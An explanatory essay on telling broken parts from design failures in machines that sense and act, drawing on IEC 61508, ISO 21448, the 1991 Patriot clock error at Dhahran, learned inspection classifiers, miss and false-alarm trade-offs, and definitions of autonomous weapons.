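# When a Machine's Error Is a Design Failure: Industrial Inspection, Robot Accidents and Autonomous Weapons

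## The question and the basic terms

Automated inspection systems remove substandard products from a production line. Typically, a system photographs each item, scores the picture for signs of a flaw, and pushes the item off the belt if the score is high enough. Industrial robots, self-driving cars and some modern weapons similarly sense, classify and act, and all of these systems sometimes classify wrongly. When a wrong classification injures someone, investigators have to work out whether a part broke, the design was wrong, or the machine did what its makers built it to do.

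These can be hard to tell apart. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, list a Chinese traffic-enforcement system that publicly shamed a woman as a jaywalker after its cameras picked up her photograph on the side of a bus. Nothing in their account suggests a broken part, and the face matching was in a sense correct, since the face was hers. Scott and Yampolskiy place the cause in the development stage and classify the failure as negligent, though preventable only with great difficulty.

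The answer affects how a machine should be repaired. A factory can replace a broken part, but if the design is wrong, every machine of that model has the same flaw and a new part won't fix it. A backup may not help either. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) point out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* that duplicate channels of identical design can protect against hardware faults, because hardware components tend to fail independently. The channels need separate designs to protect against a design fault that shows up whenever the same conditions recur.

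Money is also at stake, because the owner of a machine often bears the cost of neglected upkeep, while product liability law can move the cost of an injury to the manufacturer if a court finds the design defective. Blame is harder to assign, because a bad design may come from an honest mistake, a deliberate saving, or incompetence. Avižienis and colleagues expect that a board of inquiry or a court will have to decide whether incompetence was the cause. They also observe that people often recognise a deliberate trade-off as a fault only after the system has behaved unacceptably.

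### From fault to error to failure

Avižienis and colleagues define their terms starting from the service a system delivers to its users. A failure occurs when that service stops being correct. An error is a wrong part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. A fault can be a defect in a part, program, dataset or specification, or a disturbance from outside.

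If a smear of grease settles on the camera lens of a sorting line that checks glass jars for chipped rims, the smear is a fault. It stays dormant while it blurs only empty belt. When a chipped rim passes behind the smear, the fault becomes active, and the stored picture has a grey patch where the chip should be. That patch is an error, although it has not yet affected anything outside the machine. The program then gives the blurred picture too low a score, so the error has spread to the score. The air jet does not fire, the chipped jar drops into the crate with the good ones, and the inspection system has failed. Engineers call this a miss, meaning that the system does not detect a flaw that is present. Rejecting a sound jar would be a false alarm.

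The chain repeats at every level of a system. The camera's failure to deliver a usable picture is an external fault for the scoring program. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) describes the same pattern in self-driving cars, where a noisy camera image leads to an error in detecting an object and then to an error in estimating the car's position. The paper distinguishes primary errors, caused by a module's own poor performance, from propagated errors, caused by bad input. A reliability model that ignores propagation may underestimate the risk that the whole system fails.

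Many errors never get that far. A second camera at another angle might catch the chip, or the jar behind the smear might be sound, so the blurred picture does no damage.

Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, so someone has to judge how far back to trace the cause. On their account, an external fault such as the grease usually does harm only where there is already a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets it in. The missing lens check fits that description, since a machine that checked its own lens would have stopped the line. "The lens was dirty" and "the design was bad" can therefore both be true of the same jar. The night shift needs to know about the grease, and the manufacturer about the missing check.

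A machine can comply with its specification, the statement of what it is supposed to do, and still fail. Suppose the specification requires the machine to reject any item with a chip longer than two millimetres, and a customer cuts a lip on a one-millimetre chip. Avižienis and colleagues would count this as a failure because they measure failure against the function the system is meant to serve, not against the written description of that function. They call the defect in the description a specification fault, and they concede that failures of this kind can be "subjective and disputable", since people may notice that the description was inadequate only when they see the consequences.

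They treat "malfunction" as another word for a failure. For sorting causes, it is more useful to restrict the term to behaviour that departs from what the system was specified to do. The one-millimetre chip is then a failure but not a malfunction. Safety engineers make a related distinction between random hardware failures, which come from physical wear, and systematic failures, which can be removed only by changing the design or procedure. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) gives an example in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event down to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The tree has one entry for random hardware failure and another for the insufficient performance of a machine-learned sign detector, which can set off the unwanted event even when all its components are intact.

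None of these words has a fixed meaning across engineering. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticizes this inconsistency and adopts the definitions in ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, a software engineering standard. In that standard, an error can be a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault is the manifestation of an error in the software. The programmer's error therefore comes before the fault, whereas Avižienis and colleagues put the fault before the error. Anyone comparing two accident investigations should check which order each one follows.

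### Hazard, harm and accident

Many engineers describe the step from a failed machine to an injured person using the terms of IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic control systems. Ladkin (2008) reviews the standard's definitions in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*. Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health, including damage that comes about indirectly through property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. The chipped jar is a hazard from the moment inspection misses it, and the harm occurs when it cuts a customer's lip.

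The standard has no term for an accident. It defines a "hazardous event" as a hazardous situation that results in harm, but Ladkin objects that the standard gives no guidance on how close to the harm the event has to be. If a cyclist rides out of a driveway and a car on the wrong side of the road hits the bicycle, riding out was a cause of the injury, but most people would consider the collision the event that matters. The same problem arises with the jar, where the miss, the packing and the opening of the lid were all causes of the cut. Ladkin reports that engineers in practice use "hazardous event" for an accident or its direct precursor.

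The safety researcher Nancy Leveson defines an accident as an "undesired and unplanned (but not necessarily unexpected) event" that causes at least a specified level of loss, a definition Scott and Yampolskiy quote. By this definition, the cut lip is an accident but the miss is not. If the factory finds the jar in time, a failure has occurred without an accident. An accident can also occur without a failure, when every component delivers its service correctly and someone still gets hurt.

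Rulebooks differ on what kind of loss counts, and how much. In November 2007 an Airbus A340 from Madrid landed hard at Quito and overran the runway. Nobody was injured, but the aircraft had to be scrapped. Ladkin notes that this was an accident under the US aviation rules but not a hazardous event under IEC 61508.

Leveson defines an accident as "not necessarily unexpected", so calling an event an accident in this sense doesn't excuse anyone, as it tends to in ordinary speech. Car crashes, for example, are accidents even though everyone foresees that they will happen. Scott and Yampolskiy draw a sharper distinction, calling a failure "accidental" if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it and "negligent" if somebody could have. They warn against reading legal meanings into either label.

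### Sensor, decision rule, actuator

The jar-sorting machine has a sensor, a decision rule and an actuator. The sensor is the camera. The decision rule is the program that gives each picture a score and reports a flaw if the score is above a set value, called the threshold. Engineers may write the rule by hand or train it on example pictures. The actuator is the air jet that removes the jar. IEC 61508 similarly describes control systems as systems that respond to input signals and generate output signals to make equipment operate as desired.

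Researchers divide self-driving cars in a similar way. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a model with perception, control and actuation stages, where a perception fault gives the control stage corrupted information about the surroundings. One of its examples, similar to the greasy lens, is contamination of the sensor material, which commonly causes black pixels in a camera image.

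An autonomous weapon fits the description too. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, could detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). Its sensor is a radar receiver, its decision rule identifies which signals count as enemy radar, and its actuator is the drone itself, which flies into the source of the signal.

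When a weapon strikes the wrong object or a sorting machine rejects a sound jar, a faulty or inadequate rule has turned a sensor reading into the wrong action. The argument for comparing the two is that engineers treat the rejected jar as a design problem they can measure and reduce, so they should treat the wrongful attack as a design problem too.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human action. Governments have argued over the details for more than a decade. A 2012 US Department of Defense directive, updated in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon system that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*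 (2023) gives the full wording, which includes weapons that a human supervises and can override. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends mainly on the human operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

As of March 2026, countries had not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), provisionally describes such a system as one or more weapons combined with other technology into a single working system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening to carry out those tasks. A system can still meet this description if a person set the target's parameters beforehand, just as the machine on the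 sorting line rejects jars by itself even though a person chose the threshold.

The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a meeting preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* that the group had adopted a final characterization by consensus on 4 September 2026. Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had brought in "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, so the December wording is not a reliable guide to the final text. The consensus did not extend to what should follow, as Austria wanted negotiations on a binding protocol and Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

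Even with fixed definitions, particular weapons are hard to classify. Under the US directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. In a Just Security example, a commander sends a drone swarm against one particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks nearby, it is unclear whether a human selected those targets. Classification also depends on how a weapon is used. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator makes the final decision to attack. If a military dropped that rule, the same hardware would become an autonomous weapon.

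It is also debatable where the weapon ends. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that the software that merges sensor feeds and assigns targets to drones should count as an autonomous weapon once it can select and engage targets without an operator. If that is right, the weapon's three parts need not be in the same machine. The sensor could be a satellite, the decision rule could run in a command post, and the actuator could be whichever drone is nearest. An investigator who examined only the drone would miss the software that chose the target.

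### Malfunction in official definitions of an AI incident

Official definitions of harm from artificial intelligence (AI) do not require a malfunction. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harms such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or violations of human rights. The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance involving an AI system that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so, whereas IEC 61508 defines a hazard as any potential source of harm.

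The European Union's AI Act has a narrower category, the "serious incident", which helps determine what providers of high-risk systems must report to the authorities. It covers an "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to death, serious harm to health or other listed outcomes. The word "incident" would be redundant if only malfunctions counted. The Act does not apply to systems for exclusively military use, but the 2012 US directive also covered more than malfunctions. As the Federation of American Scientists quoted it, the directive listed human error, coding errors and enemy cyberattacks alongside malfunctions as causes of weapon failure.

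A drone strike in Ukraine shows how the OECD's wording applies to a weapon. In July 2026 a Russian drone with an autonomous targeting system reportedly selected and struck a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, killing three civilians. The entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine*, is AI-generated, and the OECD does not present it as its official view. It classes the strike as an AI incident because the system's use led directly to the deaths. That classification did not require knowing whether the targeting software mistook the gas station for something else or hit the kind of target its makers intended.

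## Broken parts, faulty designs and machines that work as specified

An incident monitor can record a harm without identifying its cause, but engineers need to know the cause to prevent a repeat. IEC 61508 divides failures into two classes, random hardware failures and systematic failures. A more recent standard for cars adds a third class for machines that are hazardous even though nothing in them has broken.

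### Random and systematic failures

IEC 61508 defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from "one or more of the possible degradation mechanisms in the hardware". For example, a relay contact corrodes, or a solder joint cracks after years of heating and cooling. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but a manufacturer with thousands in service can estimate how many will fail in a year.

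The definition doesn't cover everything that looks random. Morgan (2018) called it incomplete in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a system safety mailing list. Morgan's example was a few stray photons that change a bit in a computer's memory. The change comes at a random time, but the chip has not degraded.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on the use of AI in safety systems, repeats the IEC 61508 definition of a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" that can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or something similar. Software failures are systematic because code doesn't wear out. A bug is in the program from release and causes a failure whenever the program receives an input that triggers it. According to ISO/IEC, safety engineers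 concentrated on random hardware failures while they built safety functions from hardware alone, and turned to systematic failures as software took over more of those functions.

The two classes call for different defences, which the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets out in its guidance for hazardous plants. HSE's *Control systems* recommends reliable hardware, redundancy and regular testing against random failures. Against systematic failures, it recommends careful management of the system throughout its life, from specification to modification, along with independence and diversity.

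Redundancy works in the first case because independent failures rarely coincide. Suppose a press has a sensor that should stop it when a hand comes near, and wear makes the sensor fail one time in a hundred. The factory adds a second sensor of the same model, wired so that either one can stop the press. If the two wear out independently, both will fail at once one time in ten thousand.

If two intact sensors are of a model that cannot detect a black glove, they will miss it as often as one would, and adding more of the same model would not help.

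Even failures from wear are rarely as independent as the first calculation assumes, since two sensors may share a power supply or be serviced by the same careless technician. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* counts a layer of protection as independent only if engineers can demonstrate that no common cause could disable both it and another layer. Diversity helps, and HSE suggests using a different technology, manufacturer or software for the second system. A factory might pair an optical sensor with a pressure mat, for example. But both products can have the same gap if their suppliers work from a specification that overlooks people reaching in from behind.

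### Safe, dangerous, detected and undetected failures

Engineers also sort failures by their effect. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Typology of failure rates* explains that IEC 61508 classes a failure as dangerous if it could put the safety system in a dangerous state or leave it unable to do its job, and as safe if it could not. For example, a fenced robot may have a switch on the rear gate that should stop the arm when someone opens the gate. If the switch breaks and signals that a shut gate is open, the arm stops unnecessarily and the factory loses some production, but the machine is in its safe state. If the switch sticks and signals that an open gate is shut, someone can walk in while the arm is moving.

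A dangerous failure does less damage if the system or its operators find it quickly. The switch might have two contacts that should always change together, so that the controller can stop the arm when they disagree. Without such a check, the failure stays hidden until a technician tests the gate or somebody opens it and relies on it to stop the arm.

The risk from hidden failures is easy to estimate. Suppose the switch has a dangerous undetected failure rate of one in a million per hour, which amounts to about one failure in 114 years of continuous use. A technician tests it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. The probability that it fails at some point during the year is about 0.0088. The failure is as likely to come in one month as in another, so on average it stays hidden for half the year. The average probability that the switch is already dead when someone opens the gate is therefore

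0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0044.

In a company with a thousand such gates, about four would have a dead switch on a typical day.

IEC 61508 groups probabilities like this into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with level 4 the strictest. *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* (Fowler, 2022) reproduces the table of levels. SIL 2 runs from 0.001 to just under 0.01, so the gate switch falls within it. If the technician tested the switch every month, the average would drop to about 0.0004, in the SIL 3 band. If the technician tested it every three years, the average would rise to about 0.013, in the SIL 1 band, although the hardware would be the same. HSE warns that the integrity of a system with few automatic checks depends critically on the interval between tests.

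The calculation applies only to a gate that people seldom open. HSE sets the limit at one demand a year. If workers open the gate every shift, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead, and SIL 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The same switch would narrowly miss that requirement and qualify only for SIL 1.

The calculation also assumes that the yearly test finds every failure and that repairs take no time. More seriously, it covers only random hardware failures. If the programmer wired the gate signal to the wrong robot, the result would still be 0.0044. IEC 61508 addresses such mistakes by regulating how people specify, design and check a system, with stricter requirements at higher SILs. A manufacturer therefore needs to show more than a calculated probability in the SIL 2 band.

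Fowler raises a broader objection to safety work that centres on reliability. A safety function can work every time and still leave too much risk, because in some situations it doesn't help even when it operates. It can also operate at the wrong moment and create a new danger, as when a car brakes hard on an empty road. In earlier research on rail and air traffic standards, Fowler judged some of them "wholly inadequate" because they focused too much on whether safety systems fail and too little on how much risk they remove when they work.

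### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery was supposed to protect the nearby air base, but it did not fire. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, traced the failure to software.

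When the Patriot's radar detected an object that looked like a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where a Scud would be a moment later. It then processed only the radar returns from that region, called the range gate. If the object appeared there, the system confirmed it as a Scud and could attack it.

The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer had to convert this count into seconds to use it in the prediction. In binary, one tenth is 0.000110011001100..., with the pattern repeating forever, much as one third is 0.333... in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it had to cut the number off, and each tenth of a second came out slightly short. GAO's figures imply a loss of about 0.000000095 seconds each time.

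The loss grew with every tick. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times, and the error reaches about a third of a second. A Scud covers more than half a kilometre in that time. GAO calculated how far the range gate would move away from the target:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
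| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances correspond to a missile flying at about 2,000 metres per second. GAO elsewhere gives a Scud's speed as roughly Mach 5, which would make the shift after 100 hours nearer 575 metres. The difference hardly matters, because the system lost its target after about 20 hours of operation, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

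The Army had some warning from Israeli forces, who also used Patriots and had attached data recorders to theirs. US commanders had decided against recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. On 11 February the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Officials there said the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. The shift grows in proportion to time, so it would reach 50 percent after about 20 hours, but nobody at the project office did that calculation.

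The office corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later it told users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, without specifying how long. Officials presumed that no one would run a battery long enough to lose targets. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, crews could have removed the error by restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

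This was a systematic failure. GAO found no broken part, and a second battery with the same software and running time would have looked in the same wrong place. As with wear, performance got worse with use, and a restart restored it. But the error grew at a fixed rate that anyone with the program could have calculated in advance.

It is less clear whose mistake it was. The Patriot's designers had expected it to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to Mach 2, and to move to a new site after a few hours. After four hours the clock would be wrong by about 0.014 seconds, in which an aircraft at Mach 2 covers only about nine metres. The arithmetic was adequate for that job, but it became dangerous when the Army gave the system a faster target and left it running for days. IEC 61508's definition of a systematic failure doesn't require an investigator to choose between the programmer and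 the commander, because new software would have removed the cause, but so would a rule about restarting or a warning that gave the number of hours the system could safely run.

### Where control-system failures begin

At Dhahran, part of the cause was an assumption about use that went back to the original design. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) looks at how often the causes of failure lie that far back. It analyses 34 incidents involving control systems and assigns each a primary cause at one stage of the system's life. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports the shares:

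| Stage at which the primary cause arose | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

Specification and design together account for 59 percent. In most of these cases, the system was flawed before anyone installed it, and even perfect maintenance would not have removed the flaw. Schäbe (2025) draws a similar lesson in *Systematic Failures and Proability*, naming hazard analysis and the specification of safety measures as a main defence against systematic failures.

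The percentages should be trusted less than they often are, because the study covered only 34 incidents. The 44 percent attributed to specification is 15 cases, and moving one case to another stage changes the result by three points. Even if the 34 were a random sample of all control-system incidents, the true share for specification could plausibly be between about 29 and 61 percent. The analysis is also old. HSE updated the references for the 2003 edition but kept the incident analysis from the first edition of 1995, maintaining that the lessons still apply. The incidents therefore predate today's machine-learned inspection systems and self-driving cars.

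The study's categories also cannot be compared directly with IEC 61508's two classes. Each category is a stage in a system's life, so an incident in which a part wore out has to go under one of them, probably maintenance. The study supports the claim that specifications deserve close attention, but it does not estimate how many incidents came from random hardware failures.

### Functional insufficiency

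Some systems cause harm even though every part is intact and the program runs as intended. Car makers faced this problem when they began selling vehicles that use cameras and radar to brake and steer. Their main safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from electronics that malfunction, on the assumption that the intended function is safe. ISO (2022) published a companion standard, ISO 21448, for cases where that assumption is false.

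The companion standard covers two kinds of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or flaw in the description of what the system is supposed to do. For example, if the designers of a cruise control don't fully specify the following distance, the car may drive too close to the one in front. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as the range of a sensor. Either kind can have no effect until a particular circumstance on the road, called a triggering condition, activates it.

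In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle at that moment. The insufficiency is the limited accuracy of the object-recognition system. Like the grease on the jar sorter's lens, the insufficiency causes no harm until the wrong object appears, but a mechanic inspecting the braking system would find nothing to clean or replace.

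Several insufficiencies may have to coincide before anyone gets hurt. ISO describes a car that steers itself on highways and uses a camera to check that the driver is paying attention. In one circumstance the steering system chooses a wrong path, and in another the camera fails to detect an inattentive driver. This kind of accident requires both circumstances at once and a driver who is not watching the road.

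ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults. They meet IEC 61508's definition well enough, because they have fixed causes that only a change to the design or its use will remove. ISO's standard treats them as a separate class because the remedies differ. Engineers find an ordinary software fault by comparing the program with its specification. That comparison is of little use when the specification is wrong or when no available sensor can meet it. In those cases, engineers have to search for dangerous situations, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

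*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) works through an example of what can go wrong without that search. In the example, a car has a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car is on a similar road close to a motorway, but its perception system wrongly places it on the motorway. The car offers the feature, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

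When Abbaspour and colleagues, who work for the chip maker Qualcomm, assessed this hazard using ISO 26262, it got the lowest rating, which brings no special safety requirements. The driver is responsible for checking that the road is suitable, so the standard procedure treats the feature as not critical for safety. Under ISO 21448, the same scenario was severe enough and hard enough to control to need further assessment. This was a desk exercise, and the researchers assumed that the remaining risk would turn out too high, but it shows that a safety team can drop a hazard from its list by asking only about malfunctions.

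ISO 21448 covers only road vehicles, but its central idea also applies to other machines. An inspection system that cannot resolve a one-millimetre chip has a performance insufficiency, and a rule that allows such chips even though they can cut a customer's lip is an insufficiency of specification.

### Where a learned classifier's mistakes belong

Suppose a jar-sorting machine uses a program trained on thousands of labelled photographs, and it passes a chipped jar as sound. This is arguably a random failure. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) attributes the significant error rates of learned components partly to their "inherently statistical nature". As with the relays, engineers can estimate how many jars the machine will get wrong in a year, but they cannot predict which ones.

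The resemblance is superficial, though, because nothing in the classifier has degraded. If its makers have stopped training it, the program will normally give the same picture the same score today and next month. The randomness comes from which jars come down the belt. A factory that added a second copy of the program as a safeguard would therefore get the same wrong answer twice. A different program trained on the same photographs might do better, or it might make the same mistakes.

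A classifier's error is closer to a systematic failure, since the cause remains until someone retrains or redesigns the classifier. ISO/IEC partly takes this view by extending the usual measures against systematic failures to AI. But those measures were easier to apply when engineers wrote down what a function should do and then checked the program against it. With a learned component, as the National Academies put it, the training examples are the specification. Nobody can collect an example of every possible input, so the specification is always incomplete.

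Two engineers might therefore disagree about whether a classifier that misjudged a jar departed from its specification. One might argue that it did, because the machine was required to reject chipped jars. The other might argue that the program had no instruction it could have broken, because the training set contained no jar like this one.

The third class avoids this dispute, because a functional insufficiency doesn't require a departure from anything. ISO expressly includes the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms, and gives misclassification by an algorithm as an example of a performance insufficiency. For a single wrong answer by an intact, trained classifier, that is usually the best label. It still leaves the investigator with the job of finding out why the performance was insufficient, and the explanations differ a good deal:

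- An annotator may have marked chipped jars as sound. The dataset then contains a plain fault, which someone can find and correct.
- The training photographs may leave out part of the work, for instance jars of green glass. This amounts to a gap in the specification.
- The program may have learned a shortcut. The National Academies describe a classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear.
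- The jar may be of a rare type. Learning methods tend to accept more mistakes on rare cases in exchange for fewer on common ones.

Some of these mistakes also follow from a decision about money. According to the National Academies, designers who set an accuracy target weigh the cost of collecting data against the error rate and the cost of catching errors elsewhere in the system. They also choose a threshold, which trades misses against false alarms. When a classifier errs at the rate its designers accepted, the error is hard to call a surprise, even though no one chose which jar it would misclassify.

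Functional safety standards have been slow to deal with learned components. In 2024 ISO/IEC wrote that the mature international standards did not cover AI and that some explicitly forbade it. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the UK's Institution of Engineering and Technology, described a similar gap. Developers build AI by methods very different from those that conventional safety standards recommend, so they need another way to argue that the result is safe. For car makers, a later specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Abbaspour and colleagues use it to turn the vague aim of restricting hands-off driving to motorways into requirements that engineers can test. One requires the system to request a safe state within a tenth of a second if its confidence that it is on a permitted road falls below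 0.80.

That kind of requirement depends on the program detecting situations it cannot handle. The National Academies likewise want learned components to report how uncertain they are and to recognize unfamiliar objects, but warn that a detector for these will also make mistakes. Its developers can test it only on unfamiliar objects they have thought of, and cannot check before deployment whether those resemble the ones it will encounter. The committee concluded that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards, because they give too little weight to rare events and cannot guarantee the same performance in all conditions. ISO/IEC also points out that if a system keeps learning in service, its behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested.

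### A test for design failures

For repair and prevention, the most useful distinction is between errors that replacing a part would fix and errors that it would not. An investigator can tell them apart by asking whether an identical, unbroken unit would make the same error in the same conditions. If it would, the cause is something people specified, designed, trained or chose, and the error is a design failure in the broad sense. This idea has a basis in ISO 12489, a reliability standard that Analog Devices' *Are All Random Failures Systematic?* quotes. According to the standard, people can reproduce a systematic failure by deliberately applying the same conditions, and repair without modification will usually not remove its cause.

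The test gives a clear answer for many of the cases so far. Another Patriot battery would have lost the Scud after 100 hours. Another braking system of the same model would mistake the same road sign for a car. But a new gate switch would have stopped the robot, so the stuck one was a random hardware failure.

Repeating a test only once may mislead when the sensor is noisy. The chipmaker Analog Devices discusses a depth camera whose measurements vary randomly by about 10 millimetres. An object just inside the edge of a protected zone will sometimes appear to be outside it, and an identical camera may get the next measurement right. It therefore makes sense to repeat the test many times and compare error rates. If new cameras make the error as often as the old one did, the error rate is a result of the design, since the designer could have bought a camera with half the random variation.

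That reasoning can go too far. Analog Devices asks whether every random failure would turn out to be systematic if someone looked hard enough. When a chip burns out, its makers may find that a wider metal track would have saved it. That alone doesn't make the failure systematic, because a stronger design is nearly always imaginable. The test is whether an identical chip would fail again, and if most chips of that design last for decades in the same service, the answer is no.

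Suppose a robot has an optical sensor that stops the arm when a person comes close. The manual has no instruction to replace the sensor, so nobody does. The sensor's lamp fades until, after six years, it is too dim to detect anyone, and the arm hits a worker.

The test has different results depending on whether "the same conditions" means the conditions on the morning of the accident or those over the sensor's whole life. If the robot had a new sensor and the morning were repeated exactly, the arm would stop, which suggests that a part broke and the manufacturer has nothing to change. But a factory that bought a new robot of the same model, followed the same manual and waited six years would probably have the same accident, which suggests that the design is at fault.

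The longer period is the better choice. Under IEC 61508, correcting operating procedures or documentation can remove a systematic failure, and a replacement date in the manual would have removed this one. Analog Devices also counts a failure as systematic when designers choose components that will wear out during their intended service. It disagrees with at least one standard, which counts ageing and wear as random failures. One sensor's failure can fit both descriptions, because the exact day the lamp became too dim was a matter of chance, but its fading within the robot's working life was foreseeable.

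The case changes if the manual did tell the owner to replace the lamp every four years and the owner ignored it. An identical robot with an equally careless owner would also hit someone, so the test has to assume that people follow the instructions. Otherwise, every accident caused by neglect would count as a design failure. Replacing the lamp after four years would have prevented this accident, so it was a maintenance failure.

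Even then, the manufacturer may bear some responsibility. ISO/IEC notes that a risk assessment under IEC 61508 should consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and it is foreseeable that an owner will skip a lamp change. If the robot had measured its lamp's output and stayed off when the light was too weak, a dangerous, undetected failure would have become a detected one. If the designers could have added that check cheaply, an engineer may still call its absence a design failure, though the law uses other tests to decide whether it is a design defect.

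## Missed defects and false alarms in automated inspection

A sorting machine in working order still makes mistakes, and its specification normally includes a permitted error rate. An investigator who finds one chipped jar in a crate therefore can't tell from that alone whether anything is wrong with the machine. That depends on what error rate the designers accepted, why they accepted it, and whether the machine stays within it.

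### Four outcomes and the base rate

A jar is either chipped or sound, and the machine either rejects it or passes it, so an inspection has four possible outcomes. Rejecting a chipped jar and passing a sound one are correct. Passing a chipped jar is a miss, which factories also call an escape, and rejecting a sound one is a false alarm, which they also call a false reject.

Suppose 10,000 jars go down the line in a shift and 1 percent of them have a chip. The machine catches 95 percent of the chipped jars and wrongly rejects 2 percent of the sound ones:

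| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipped | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Sound | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

The machine catches 95 percent of the chipped jars and wrongly rejects 2 percent of the sound ones. Because sound jars outnumber chipped ones by 99 to 1, about two thirds of the rejected jars are sound. A supervisor looking through the reject bin might decide that the machine was useless, even though it classifies about 98 percent of all jars correctly.

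The base rate is the share of items that are defective before inspection. If the glassworks improved and only 0.1 percent of jars had chips, about 95 percent of the jars the same machine rejected would be sound. If the base rate rose to 10 percent, only 16 percent of the rejected jars would be sound.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure too. A machine with a disconnected air jet would pass every jar and be right 99 percent of the time, more often than the working machine. But the working machine reduces the share of chipped jars among those shipped from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,900.

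### The threshold as a design choice

The scores of chipped and sound jars overlap, because a smudge can look like a chip and a shallow chip can look like a reflection. A lower threshold therefore catches more chips but also rejects more sound jars.

To put numbers on this, assume that the scores of sound and chipped jars follow two bell curves of equal width, just far enough apart to produce the error rates above. The same camera and program would then give these results for 10,000 jars at four different thresholds:

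| Chipped jars caught | Misses | False alarms | Cost ratio that makes this threshold the best one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 21 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 10 | 77 | 12 |
| 95% | 5 | 198 | 46 |
| 99% | 1 | 841 | 580 |

The cost ratio is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. Its link to the threshold comes from signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar. Let *q* be the probability that a particular jar is chipped, given its score. Let *M* be the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Passing the jar has an expected cost of *q* × *M*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *F*. Rejecting is cheaper when

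*q* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If a miss costs 46 times as much as a false alarm, the machine should reject any jar with more than about a 2 percent chance of being chipped.

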